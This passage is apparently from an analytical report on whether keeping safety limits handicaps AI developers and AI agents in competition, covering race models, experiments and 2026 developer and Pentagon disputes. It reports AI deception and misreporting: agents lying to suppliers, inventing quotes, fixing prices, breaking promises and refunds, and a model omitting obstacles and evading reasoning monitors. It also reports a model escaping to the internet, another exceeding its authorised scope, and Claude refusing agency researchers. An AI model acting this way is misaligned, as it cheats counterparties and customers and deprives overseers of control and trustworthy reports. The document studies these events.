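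This makes racing alone much less attractive, but it doesn't settle which game the states are playing. Katzke and Futerman say that any non-negligible chance of war, lost control or political upheaval is enough to make both states prefer not to build. That is true only if a state gains little from winning when its rival isn't racing, which they assume by supposing that states seek security rather than dominance. Yet they also quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calling for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". It would take a larger danger to deter a government that wants superiority for its own sake.

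*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, works out how large. If nobody builds a superintelligence, both sides get 0. If one side builds it, there is a probability P that it destroys everyone, which costs D, and otherwise the builder gets W. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first system matters. A state whose rival holds back should hold back too if (1 − P)W − PD is less than 0, or in other words if

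P > W/(W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when P is below a certain threshold and a stag hunt when P is above it. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

The condition doesn't include how bad it would be to lose. If both sides hold back in this game, the contest never takes place and nobody loses, so a treaty that stops both from building a superintelligence removes the fear of defeat. In the drone war, a treaty on rules of engagement leaves that fear in place, because two governments that keep their rules are still at war and one of them is losing. That is why the drone war could have a desperate side that ignored L, while this game has no equivalent.

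The game is also a stag hunt over a much wider range of values here than in the drone model, where this was true only between two close thresholds. When only the winner's system can cause a disaster, a state that joins a race replaces some of its rival's risk with its own rather than adding to the total. Racing is therefore always the best reply to racing unless disaster is certain. According to the post, this changes if the loser's system could also destroy everyone. Restraint can then be best whatever the rival does, as it was for the two fleets when L was 4.

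At the other extreme, if winning gains a state more than losing costs it and doom is unlikely enough, both states prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause. Switch and Answer are then true but Common loss is false. One reader of the post suggested that a leader might value superintelligence as a chance to escape ageing and death, which could make W enormous for that leader, whatever it was for the country.

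Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for a leader and a laggard. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for both states, and pausing carries none. The chance of winning follows the same contest formula that measures decisiveness, with their σ equal to 1/m. (A state that pauses can still win, so their "pause" is closer to very careful development than to a complete stop.) Let C be the cost of catastrophe relative to a safe victory, and suppose the winner takes everything. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

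C ≥ (1 − e^(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1,

where s is 0.85, the chance that racing ends safely, B is (1 − s)/σ, e is the base of natural logarithms, and q is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. If the rival races, the state should pause only when

C ≥ s(e^B − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1.

With two equal states and σ at 0.1, both states race if C is below about 1.6. If C is between 1.6 and about 8.9, the game is a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each state should pause regardless of what the other does. Raising σ to 0.2 makes a small lead less decisive and lowers the first threshold to about 0.8. States then have less reason to race because racing improves their chance of winning by less.

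If one state has a 90% chance of winning, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does once C is above about 1, but the laggard still races until C reaches about 3.7. Roussel and colleagues use the term "subversion" for this situation, where the leader pauses while the laggard races. It matches the drone war in which China switches but America does not respond.

They think the perceived cost of losing control, C, is rising, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new safety institutes. This evidence shows more concern, but it doesn't show that any government now puts C above 1.6. They also concede that the states in their model choose only once, and that real governments contain factions with their own aims.

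The two games require different agreements. In a stag hunt, neither state wants to cheat if it trusts the other to comply, so an agreement only has to give each enough assurance that the other is complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, both want to cheat even when they trust each other, so an agreement must also change the payoffs, for example by punishing a side that breaks it.

### Arms race or suicide race?

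In another exchange on LessWrong, a newcomer defended an essay arguing that capitalist competition would lead to human extinction through AI. The newcomer claimed that competition makes alignment "structurally impossible", rather than just harder as others had said, because developers who try to align their systems will lose to those who don't.

A commenter replied that an organisation that gives up everything for speed won't survive the race either. On this view, the competitors have mistaken a suicide race for an arms race. Unlike an arms race, a suicide race is never the right strategy, so convincing the competitors that they are in one would end it. The commenter pointed out that company bosses don't poison their employees to beat a rival.

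The newcomer answered that poisoning employees would hurt a company immediately, while cutting corners on alignment helps it in the short term. On this account, the incentives lead to extinction even though nobody knowingly chooses it. The newcomer also agreed that the competitors don't believe they are in a suicide race, and took this as support for the essay.

It supports the commenter at least as much. If people run only because they underestimate the danger, the outcome depends on a mistake about r and not on competition alone. The drone model leads to the same conclusion. Switching can at most guarantee victory for one of two equal sides, which makes d a half. Against an aligned rival, even that isn't worth the risk if r is above 1/(2(1 + L)), which is 25% when L is 1 and 10% when L is 4. Two equal governments that see enough danger will therefore both keep their limits, however great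 the advantage of dropping them, so competition doesn't make alignment structurally impossible.

But the commenter's solution doesn't always work either. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that, above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation is that the other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hit everyone, so a firm that stays out still faces much of the danger but has no chance of the prize.

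The drone model can produce the same result. Let L be 1, r be 20% and d be 0.4. A side that switches alone gets 0.52, compared with 0.5 if both stay aligned. If both switch, each gets −0.04, compared with −0.12 for a side that stays aligned while the other switches. Each side does better by switching whatever the other does, so both switch, and both expect a worse outcome than losing the war. Neither has misjudged the danger, so telling them the true value of r would change nothing. An agreement that both could enforce would improve each side's expected outcome by more than half the value of a victory.

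## What happens in experiments when rule-keeping AI systems compete with rule-breaking ones?

A clean test of Cost would enter an AI model in a contest against a copy of itself with the limits removed. If the copy won more often, the limits would be a handicap in that contest. Both competitors have to come from the same model, because one of two different models may be more skilful. Researchers also have to count wins, because a model can lose a few points on a mathematics benchmark without losing any contest that matters, and a record of how often a model lies doesn't show whether lying helped.

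Some studies measure how often models lie but not which models would win. In *Four Bridges* (2026), only one agent knows that a certain room is deadly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the others in 6% of games when it was that agent, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.6 did so in every game. Current models therefore differ a great deal in how honest they are.

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from 2023, recorded AI agents' success and misconduct in text adventures. The agents could often score points by harming or deceiving other characters, and those trained only to score points tended to behave badly. But each agent played through a prewritten story alone, so ruthless agents never competed with scrupulous ones.

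### Training a model to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, made two versions of the same model compete. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then simulated 20 people with different personalities, who explained what they thought of the messages and chose the one they preferred.

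El and Zou trained the models on these reactions in two ways. In the simpler method, they trained the model to produce text like the message most of the audience preferred and the reasoning that led to it. In the second, which they call text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each member of the audience thought. They then had the trained model compete against the original on products, candidates and articles that were new to it. GPT-4o checked both models' messages for false claims and other harmful content.

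The paper reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

The gains in these figures are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3% more sales" means the trained model won 56.3% of its comparisons with the original. The increases in misconduct are relative, and the original rates were mostly very low. Two of the three pairs also combine results from different models or training methods. The 6.3-point gain came from a Llama model trained by the simpler method, whose misleading pitches rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise in misleading pitches came from a Llama model trained with text feedback. The election pair combines Llama's gain with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

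With text feedback alone, gains and falsehoods can be matched properly.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
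| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The models became less honest in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told them to stay truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another wrote that 80 people had died in a bombing, where the article gave at least 78. Both models also produced more populist rhetoric and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often.

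But the falsehoods can explain only a little of the gain in sales. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by about a third of a percentage point. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, together they would account for about a third of a point of a nearly six-point gain. For the election statements and Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation gives a ceiling of between a quarter and a half of the gain. Llama's social media posts won more often after training, although fewer of them were false. These ceilings cover only what GPT-4o flagged, and it may have missed some exaggeration.

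The experiment shows that training a model to win can make it less honest, but not that honest models lose. Only the trained model had learned what its audience liked, so a fairer comparison would use a third copy, trained on the same reactions but with every misleading message removed. In sales, that copy would probably do almost as well as the dishonest one, but its performance on social media is harder to predict.

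El and Zou also tested part of the result on people, showing them pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the rate in the simulation, so the gain in persuasiveness seems real, whatever its cause.

The study is more directly relevant to how AI systems might lose their limits. A company that trained its sales model this way would be selecting for sales even though it had asked for honesty, so it would end up with a slightly less honest model without anyone deciding to drop a rule. This is closer to Kokotajlo's argument from selection than to the drone war.

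### Games where every player breaks its word

The board game Diplomacy seems well suited to testing whether honesty is a handicap. Seven players each control a country and negotiate with one another, and a player wins by holding 18 of the 34 key cities. In 2022, Meta's AI system Cicero played it at a competitive human level. Its developers had tried to make it largely honest, though critics later pointed to promises it had broken.

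In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), language models played Diplomacy without special training. They broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They more often kept promises to defend a partner or stay neutral. They were especially likely to betray their immediate neighbours, who are natural allies early on and rivals later.

This is poor evidence about Cost, because all the models followed the same pattern, leaving no honest player to compare them with. Diplomacy also allows betrayal, so a model that lies in the game isn't ignoring any limit, and it might behave quite differently when selling insurance.

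An agent that breaks a promise may not be trying to win. *When Agents Lie* (2026) describes repeated games in which agents announce a choice before they make it. In one game, groups of five identical agents chose between a cheap and an expensive option. The Llama agents repeatedly announced the expensive option, then chose the cheap one, and earned 3 points each. GPT agents also broke their announcements often, but they settled on the expensive option and earned 2 points each. Within these groups of identical models, the rate of broken announcements did not predict how well the agents did, and it did not distinguish agents that secretly cooperated from agents that secretly took advantage.

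### The vending machine business

The longest-running head-to-head evidence comes from *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in real and simulated businesses. An AI agent gets $500, a vending machine in San Francisco, and a simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers, negotiates prices by email, stocks the machine, and handles refund requests. Some of the suppliers are dishonest. Andon Labs tells each agent that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count. An agent that lies to a supplier is therefore doing what its operator asked, even though it's breaking the law or its developer's rules.

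In a competitive version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade, and agree on prices, but each gets its own score.

The first results of 2026 seemed to support the paradox. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ended its solo year with $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Claude promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to pay. In the Arena, it agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water.

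Later rounds had less clear-cut results. Andon Labs described the May, June and September rounds in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (all 2026). TechFeed and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported on the July round, which included Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

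| Arena round | Result | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both beat Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but had given up the lying seen in Opus 4.7 |
| June | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both beat Fable 5 | Only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers and GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Opus 5 invented quotes and broke 11 truces. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one |
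| September | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 | All three lied to suppliers. None fixed prices |

The worst-behaved model lost in June and, narrowly, in July. GPT-5.5 also made more money than Opus 4.7 in an earlier match, although it refunded every customer who had bought a faulty item and Opus 4.7 refunded nobody. In September all three models were dishonest, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of honesty.

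The May round is the best evidence for Cost. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 behaved better than its Opus 4.7 but earned less. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French news report, Anthropic had taken the findings about collusion and deception into account when training Opus 4.8.

Most of its mistakes, however, had nothing to do with scruples. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and it refused to lower the price of a Coke even after customers had stopped buying. It did much better when Andon Labs had it reason less before acting, though still not as well as Opus 4.7. Reasoning less presumably didn't change its values, so much of the gap between the two models didn't come from better behaviour.

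Opus 4.8's weakness in negotiation is harder to dismiss. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and inventing rival quotes was one of Opus 4.7's tactics.

In September, such a lie may have saved Opus 5.5 money. It was paying its supplier $1.35 for each soda, and the supplier had refused its request for a discount. Opus 5.5 then told another supplier that it already paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. The new price was about a quarter lower, but nobody knows whether the supplier would have offered it without the lie.

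In other comparisons, the more honest model earned more. Running on its own, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned $15,515, more than any other model, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. GPT-6 Sol earned $14,428 and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods that a supplier had forgotten to charge for. This doesn't refute Cost, because Astra is also more expensive to run than Sol. A year of its decisions costs $810 in fees, compared with $104 for Sol. A dishonest Astra might have earned even more.

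Opus 5.5's results can mislead in the same way. It rejected collusion about thirty times, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5 in the solo test, $9,235 against $11,182, but its refusal to join cartels can't be the reason, because an agent in that test has no competitors to collude with.

Price-fixing is an odd kind of rule-breaking for testing whether rule-breakers win, because agents that agree to raise prices all earn more at their customers' expense, and none gains on the others while the agreement holds. In one run, Opus 4.8 joined a cartel and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. A model might finish the year richer because of a cartel and still come last. Breaking the agreement and undercutting the others would improve its rank more, but Opus 5 broke far more truces than its rivals in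 July and still finished second.

Andon Labs ran only four Arena games in September and five in June, and each round compared models that differ in many ways besides honesty. A match between two copies of GPT-6 Sol, with one forbidden to lie, would test Cost better than all four rounds together.

### When competition favours the user

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study how competition between misaligned models can protect their user. They imagine a user, Alice, who must choose an action a without knowing the state of the world y. She can consult k AI models, each made by a company with its own aims. Her utility is u_A(a, y), and company i's utility from her choice is U_i(a, y).

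Their condition is that some weighted combination of the companies' aims comes close to hers. There must be weights w_1 to w_k, none of them negative and adding up to at most 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

|w_1U_1(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u_A(a, y)| ≤ ε.

The smaller ε is, the closer the match. No single company has to share Alice's aims, because their biases can cancel out.

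Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who asks AI models which drug to prescribe. Each model's objective includes the patient's recovery, but also gives extra weight to drugs from the company behind the model. Suppose there are two companies, and each model's objective adds 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its company's drug. The average of the two objectives is then the patient's recovery plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor picks. Setting c to −0.1 cancels the extra 0.1 and leaves only the patient's recovery, which is exactly what the doctor wants.

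This works only if the biases are opposed. If the best treatment is sometimes no drug, both companies are biased against it, and no choice of weights removes that bias completely. Biases are least likely to be opposed where all the companies want the same thing from their users, such as more time or money.

In one version of the game, Alice tries every model and then uses only the one that serves her best. Suppose the companies choose designs that leave her more than 2ε worse off than a perfectly aligned model would. Since a weighted combination of the companies' aims matches hers to within ε, at least one company would also prefer the result an aligned model would produce. That company would gain by offering a model that behaves like an aligned one, which Alice would then choose. So the original designs can't be an equilibrium, in which no company would gain by changing its design alone.

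Collina and colleagues prove similar results for a user who consults all the models before acting. If a perfectly aligned model could lead her to her best action, she also learns that action in every equilibrium when misaligned models compete. In a third version, she reports her beliefs honestly and sometimes picks worse actions, though less often than better ones. She still does nearly as well as she would with an aligned model if that model could teach her roughly what each action is worth.

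Experiments on language models tested the condition. In one, a model with a handwritten prompt stood in for the human and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios, while a hundred rewordings of the prompt stood in for imperfectly aligned AI systems. The best weighted combination of these systems matched the "human" substantially better than the best single system did, and the same was true for film ratings. This is a fairly easy test, since rewordings of one prompt probably err in different directions. A harder test compared language models' answers to opinion polls with those of real people. Combinations of models again came closer to people's views across a wide range of questions.

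They also simulated a simple form of the game in which Alice chooses one model. She always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and sometimes much better.

The model that does the most for Alice wins that game, so a company gains by giving up its bias, whereas in the drone war scruples put a side at a disadvantage. The difference arises because Alice awards the prize and is also the person whose interests alignment is supposed to serve.

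Alice is also very well informed. The companies fix how their models will behave, and she either knows that behavior or can measure how well each model would serve her. El and Zou's audiences also chose the winner, but they saw only the messages and couldn't check a claim about silicone against the product description. When people have so little information, a model can win by seeming to serve them. A real person in Alice's position would know more than those audiences but less than Alice. She could try several models for a month, but she might miss faults that appear only in unusual situations.

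### How likely a lie is to pay

Customers in the Arena decide which vending agent wins, and they almost always buy the cheapest drink. They don't know whether an agent got its low costs by skill or by telling a supplier about a quote it invented. Only the supplier has a reason to punish the lie, and only if it finds out.

In Diplomacy, the other players can punish a lie by refusing to cooperate. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), which uses part of Cicero to detect suspicious proposals, points out that deception works only if the victim doesn't notice it. A player who recognises a false offer can ignore it and keep cities they might otherwise have lost.

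How much detection matters depends on how often the two sides expect to deal with each other. Suppose an honest agent earns 1 from each deal with a partner and expects N deals altogether, with the relationship equally likely to end after any of them. A liar earns 1 + g from each deal. After each deal, though, the partner has a chance δ of discovering the lie and refusing to deal with the liar again. The honest agent expects to earn N in total, and the liar expects

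(1 + g)N / (1 + (N − 1)δ).

Lying pays if this is larger than N, which is true when

δ < g/(N − 1).

If lying adds 20% to the profit on each deal and the agent expects eleven deals, lying pays only if the partner has less than a 2% chance of catching each lie. If the agent expects two deals, that chance must be below 20%. If there will be only one deal, lying pays no matter how likely the partner is to find out afterwards.

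This assumes that the liar can't replace the partner it loses. In Vending-Bench it often can, and Opus 5.5 told some lies to suppliers it had never dealt with before. An agent's reputation also disappears between games. In the July round, according to TechFeed, the agents knew their rivals were AI systems but saw only human pseudonyms, so they couldn't tell which model they were dealing with. Any advantage GPT-5.6 Sol might have gained from being trusted in one game therefore didn't carry over to the next.

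Some models may already take the chance of detection into account. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 lied and fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when testers tried to get it to. They warned against reading too much into one evaluation, but suggested that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect, whether or not it is the most harmful. Opus 4.8 also seemed to turn down unethical offers mainly to avoid the consequences. If that is right, better detection would make such models break fewer rules, and rule-keeping models would meet fewer rule-breakers.

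An honest agent also needs others to believe it. The agents in *Four Bridges* were sometimes sceptical of honest warnings, and in 94% of games at least one agent entered the deadly room. Only open disclosure made a difference. Steering the others away without saying why protected the group no better than deceiving it.

A war has no third party like Alice or a supplier. China's enemy will soon see that China's drones have stopped sparing civilians, but it can't respond by choosing to deal with someone else.

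## Do developers and governments drop safeguards when a rival gains?

Switch and Answer are claims about how people behave. The clearest evidence for them would be a developer or government removing a limit because a rival was pulling ahead, and the rival then doing the same. No public case up to late November 2026 quite fits. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down what they might do if a rival is less careful, and the US military has tried to make Anthropic give up some of its limits.

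### What the developers' policies allow

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company checks whether a new model could help cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model with "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking needs strong safeguards before release. A "Critical" model, which could create an unprecedented kind of threat, also needs them during development. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

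Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI says that if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim to be more protective.

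This differs slightly from Switch because the trigger is a rival's dangerous release, whether or not OpenAI is losing to anyone. The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. A company under commercial pressure might find that reasoning convenient.

The last condition stops companies with this clause from driving each other down indefinitely. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10 and a careless developer releases a dangerous system with a score of 3. OpenAI could drop from 8 to 4. Another company with the same clause could also drop to 4, but neither could use the other's drop to justify going lower. The least careful developer therefore sets the floor, so a single developer can lower it for everyone. OpenAI would have to announce that it was using the clause, and it doesn't appear to have done so.

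Anthropic made a bigger change. Its original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

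Anthropic blamed a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix on competitors describes three situations. Two involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

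- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their level of protection, and will delay until it can.
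- If a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these requires Anthropic to delay when a careless rival is level or ahead, as in the drone war. In the second, Anthropic promises restraint if others show it, as a sensible player would in a stag hunt. But the promise depends on strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so uncertainty about even one releases Anthropic from it.

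The new policy is the best documentary evidence for Switch, but Anthropic gave up less than it might seem. It dropped a promise to stop building models but kept the protections on its models. It still plans to maintain its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, or stronger ones, whatever its rivals do. The old promise was also weaker than many people thought, since Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

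Competition was not the only reason for the change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another argument, that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive protections or even a pause. Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

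The closest case to the drone war is a dispute over what the US military may do with Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In July 2025 Anthropic and three other American companies won defence contracts worth up to $200 million each. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon then wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses".

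*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, describes two exceptions that Anthropic asked for. Anthropic would not allow fully autonomous weapons, because it did not believe current models were reliable enough and thought they would endanger American troops and civilians. It also refused to allow mass domestic surveillance of Americans, which it called a violation of fundamental rights.

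The negotiations failed. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, announced the same day that he would have Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government bar contractors from using a company's products. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies, but not Anthropic, in its classified systems.

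Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found the measures "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*) and held that they were unlawful retaliation. Her order did not require the military to buy anything. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the department may decide that Anthropic's restrictions make Claude the wrong product and choose another supplier, but it may not punish the company for refusing its terms.

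On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence the majority found sufficient. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a potential military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared people might die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. The majority thought this fear reasonable, and held that the law did not require Anthropic to have hostile intent.

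Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) said the court would probably agree to rehear it. Until Anthropic wins, contractors who rely on Claude for government work run a legal risk.

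The dispute resembles the drone war because a military wanted fewer limits on its AI. But the department was not reacting to a defeat or to a Chinese fleet without rules. It also asked for all *lawful* uses, so American law would still have applied, whereas China's drones in the story disregard international protocol. Of Anthropic's two objections, the one to autonomous weapons is mostly about reliability, so a better model might resolve it. A better model would not resolve the objection to surveillance, but dropping that objection would do little to help anyone win a battle.

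The limits were also the supplier's own, and it kept them. This is closer to Kokotajlo's argument from selection than to Switch. The Pentagon's classified systems ended up with other companies' models because the department could change suppliers, and no company had to abandon its values for that to happen. The new suppliers may have negotiated limits of their own, but evidently none that the department found unacceptable.

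Selection worked in the other direction among the public, where Harris and Cho report a surge in Claude's adoption after the government's actions. They also report new caution among contractors. A headline in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* refers to Anthropic expanding its business through the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, despite the Pentagon's blacklist. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for its limits, but other customers seem to have liked them or not minded them.

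Excluding Anthropic may have hurt the Pentagon as well. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, asked the appeals court to reconsider. They pointed to the department's continued interest in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, as a sign of what the country could lose by excluding the company while competing with China. If the most capable supplier insists on limits, a military that refuses all limits may have to accept a weaker model. The officials also warned that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

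The appeals court's reasoning nevertheless contains a serious argument for Cost. A commander who can't predict when a model will refuse may not rely on it for anything important, even tasks it would have done. The handicap could then be much larger than the loss of the forbidden tasks alone. Working out the rules before a battle, as General Perkins suggested, would reduce this handicap if the developer and the military can agree on them.

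### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed their training more than once in the second half of 2026, so competitive pressure did not make restraint impossible.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Its 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites concerns about the break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. On 1 September, the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. It began releasing Astra two days later.

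It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its rule or bent it. The 2025 framework called for a halt at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI was rewriting the framework just as Astra approached that level. But the company had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before reaching that level. The new monitoring also adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and a less careful rival would avoid this alignment tax.

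There is some disputed evidence from the same summer that safeguards eroded. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company replied that the team remains.

In the next, broader halt, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. On 20 September a model in training had exploited a badly configured network setting and reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, according to Business Today, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Later that month Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cancelled the October release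 of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

Anthropic's pauses are less well documented. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since told Axios it delayed a stage of pretraining (the first and longest part of a model's training) to strengthen security.

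OpenAI did not return to its old pace after the pauses ended. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new requirements that "slow the pace of model releases", including stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI had, however, released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the day before, on 17 November, about two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1's planned October release. According to OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger thezvi analyses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors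 that read its reasoning. Thezvi concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become less trustworthy as models get better at recognising them.

There is little sign that either company lost its position because of the pauses. Exame reports that the next models at OpenAI and Anthropic surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research. But both companies slowed down in the same months, so neither paused while the other moved ahead.

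The delays were also short. With task lengths doubling every four months, an 11-day halt leaves a developer about 6% behind, while a six-month delay would leave it 65% behind. The pauses show that companies will accept a small handicap after a frightening incident, but nobody yet knows whether they would accept a large one, or keep accepting small ones while a careless rival gained on them.

### When rivals match restraint

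In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI promised to do the same. OpenAI's response is Answer in reverse, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

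Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top". In a sequel, he says that many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. This claim is hard to assess without figures.

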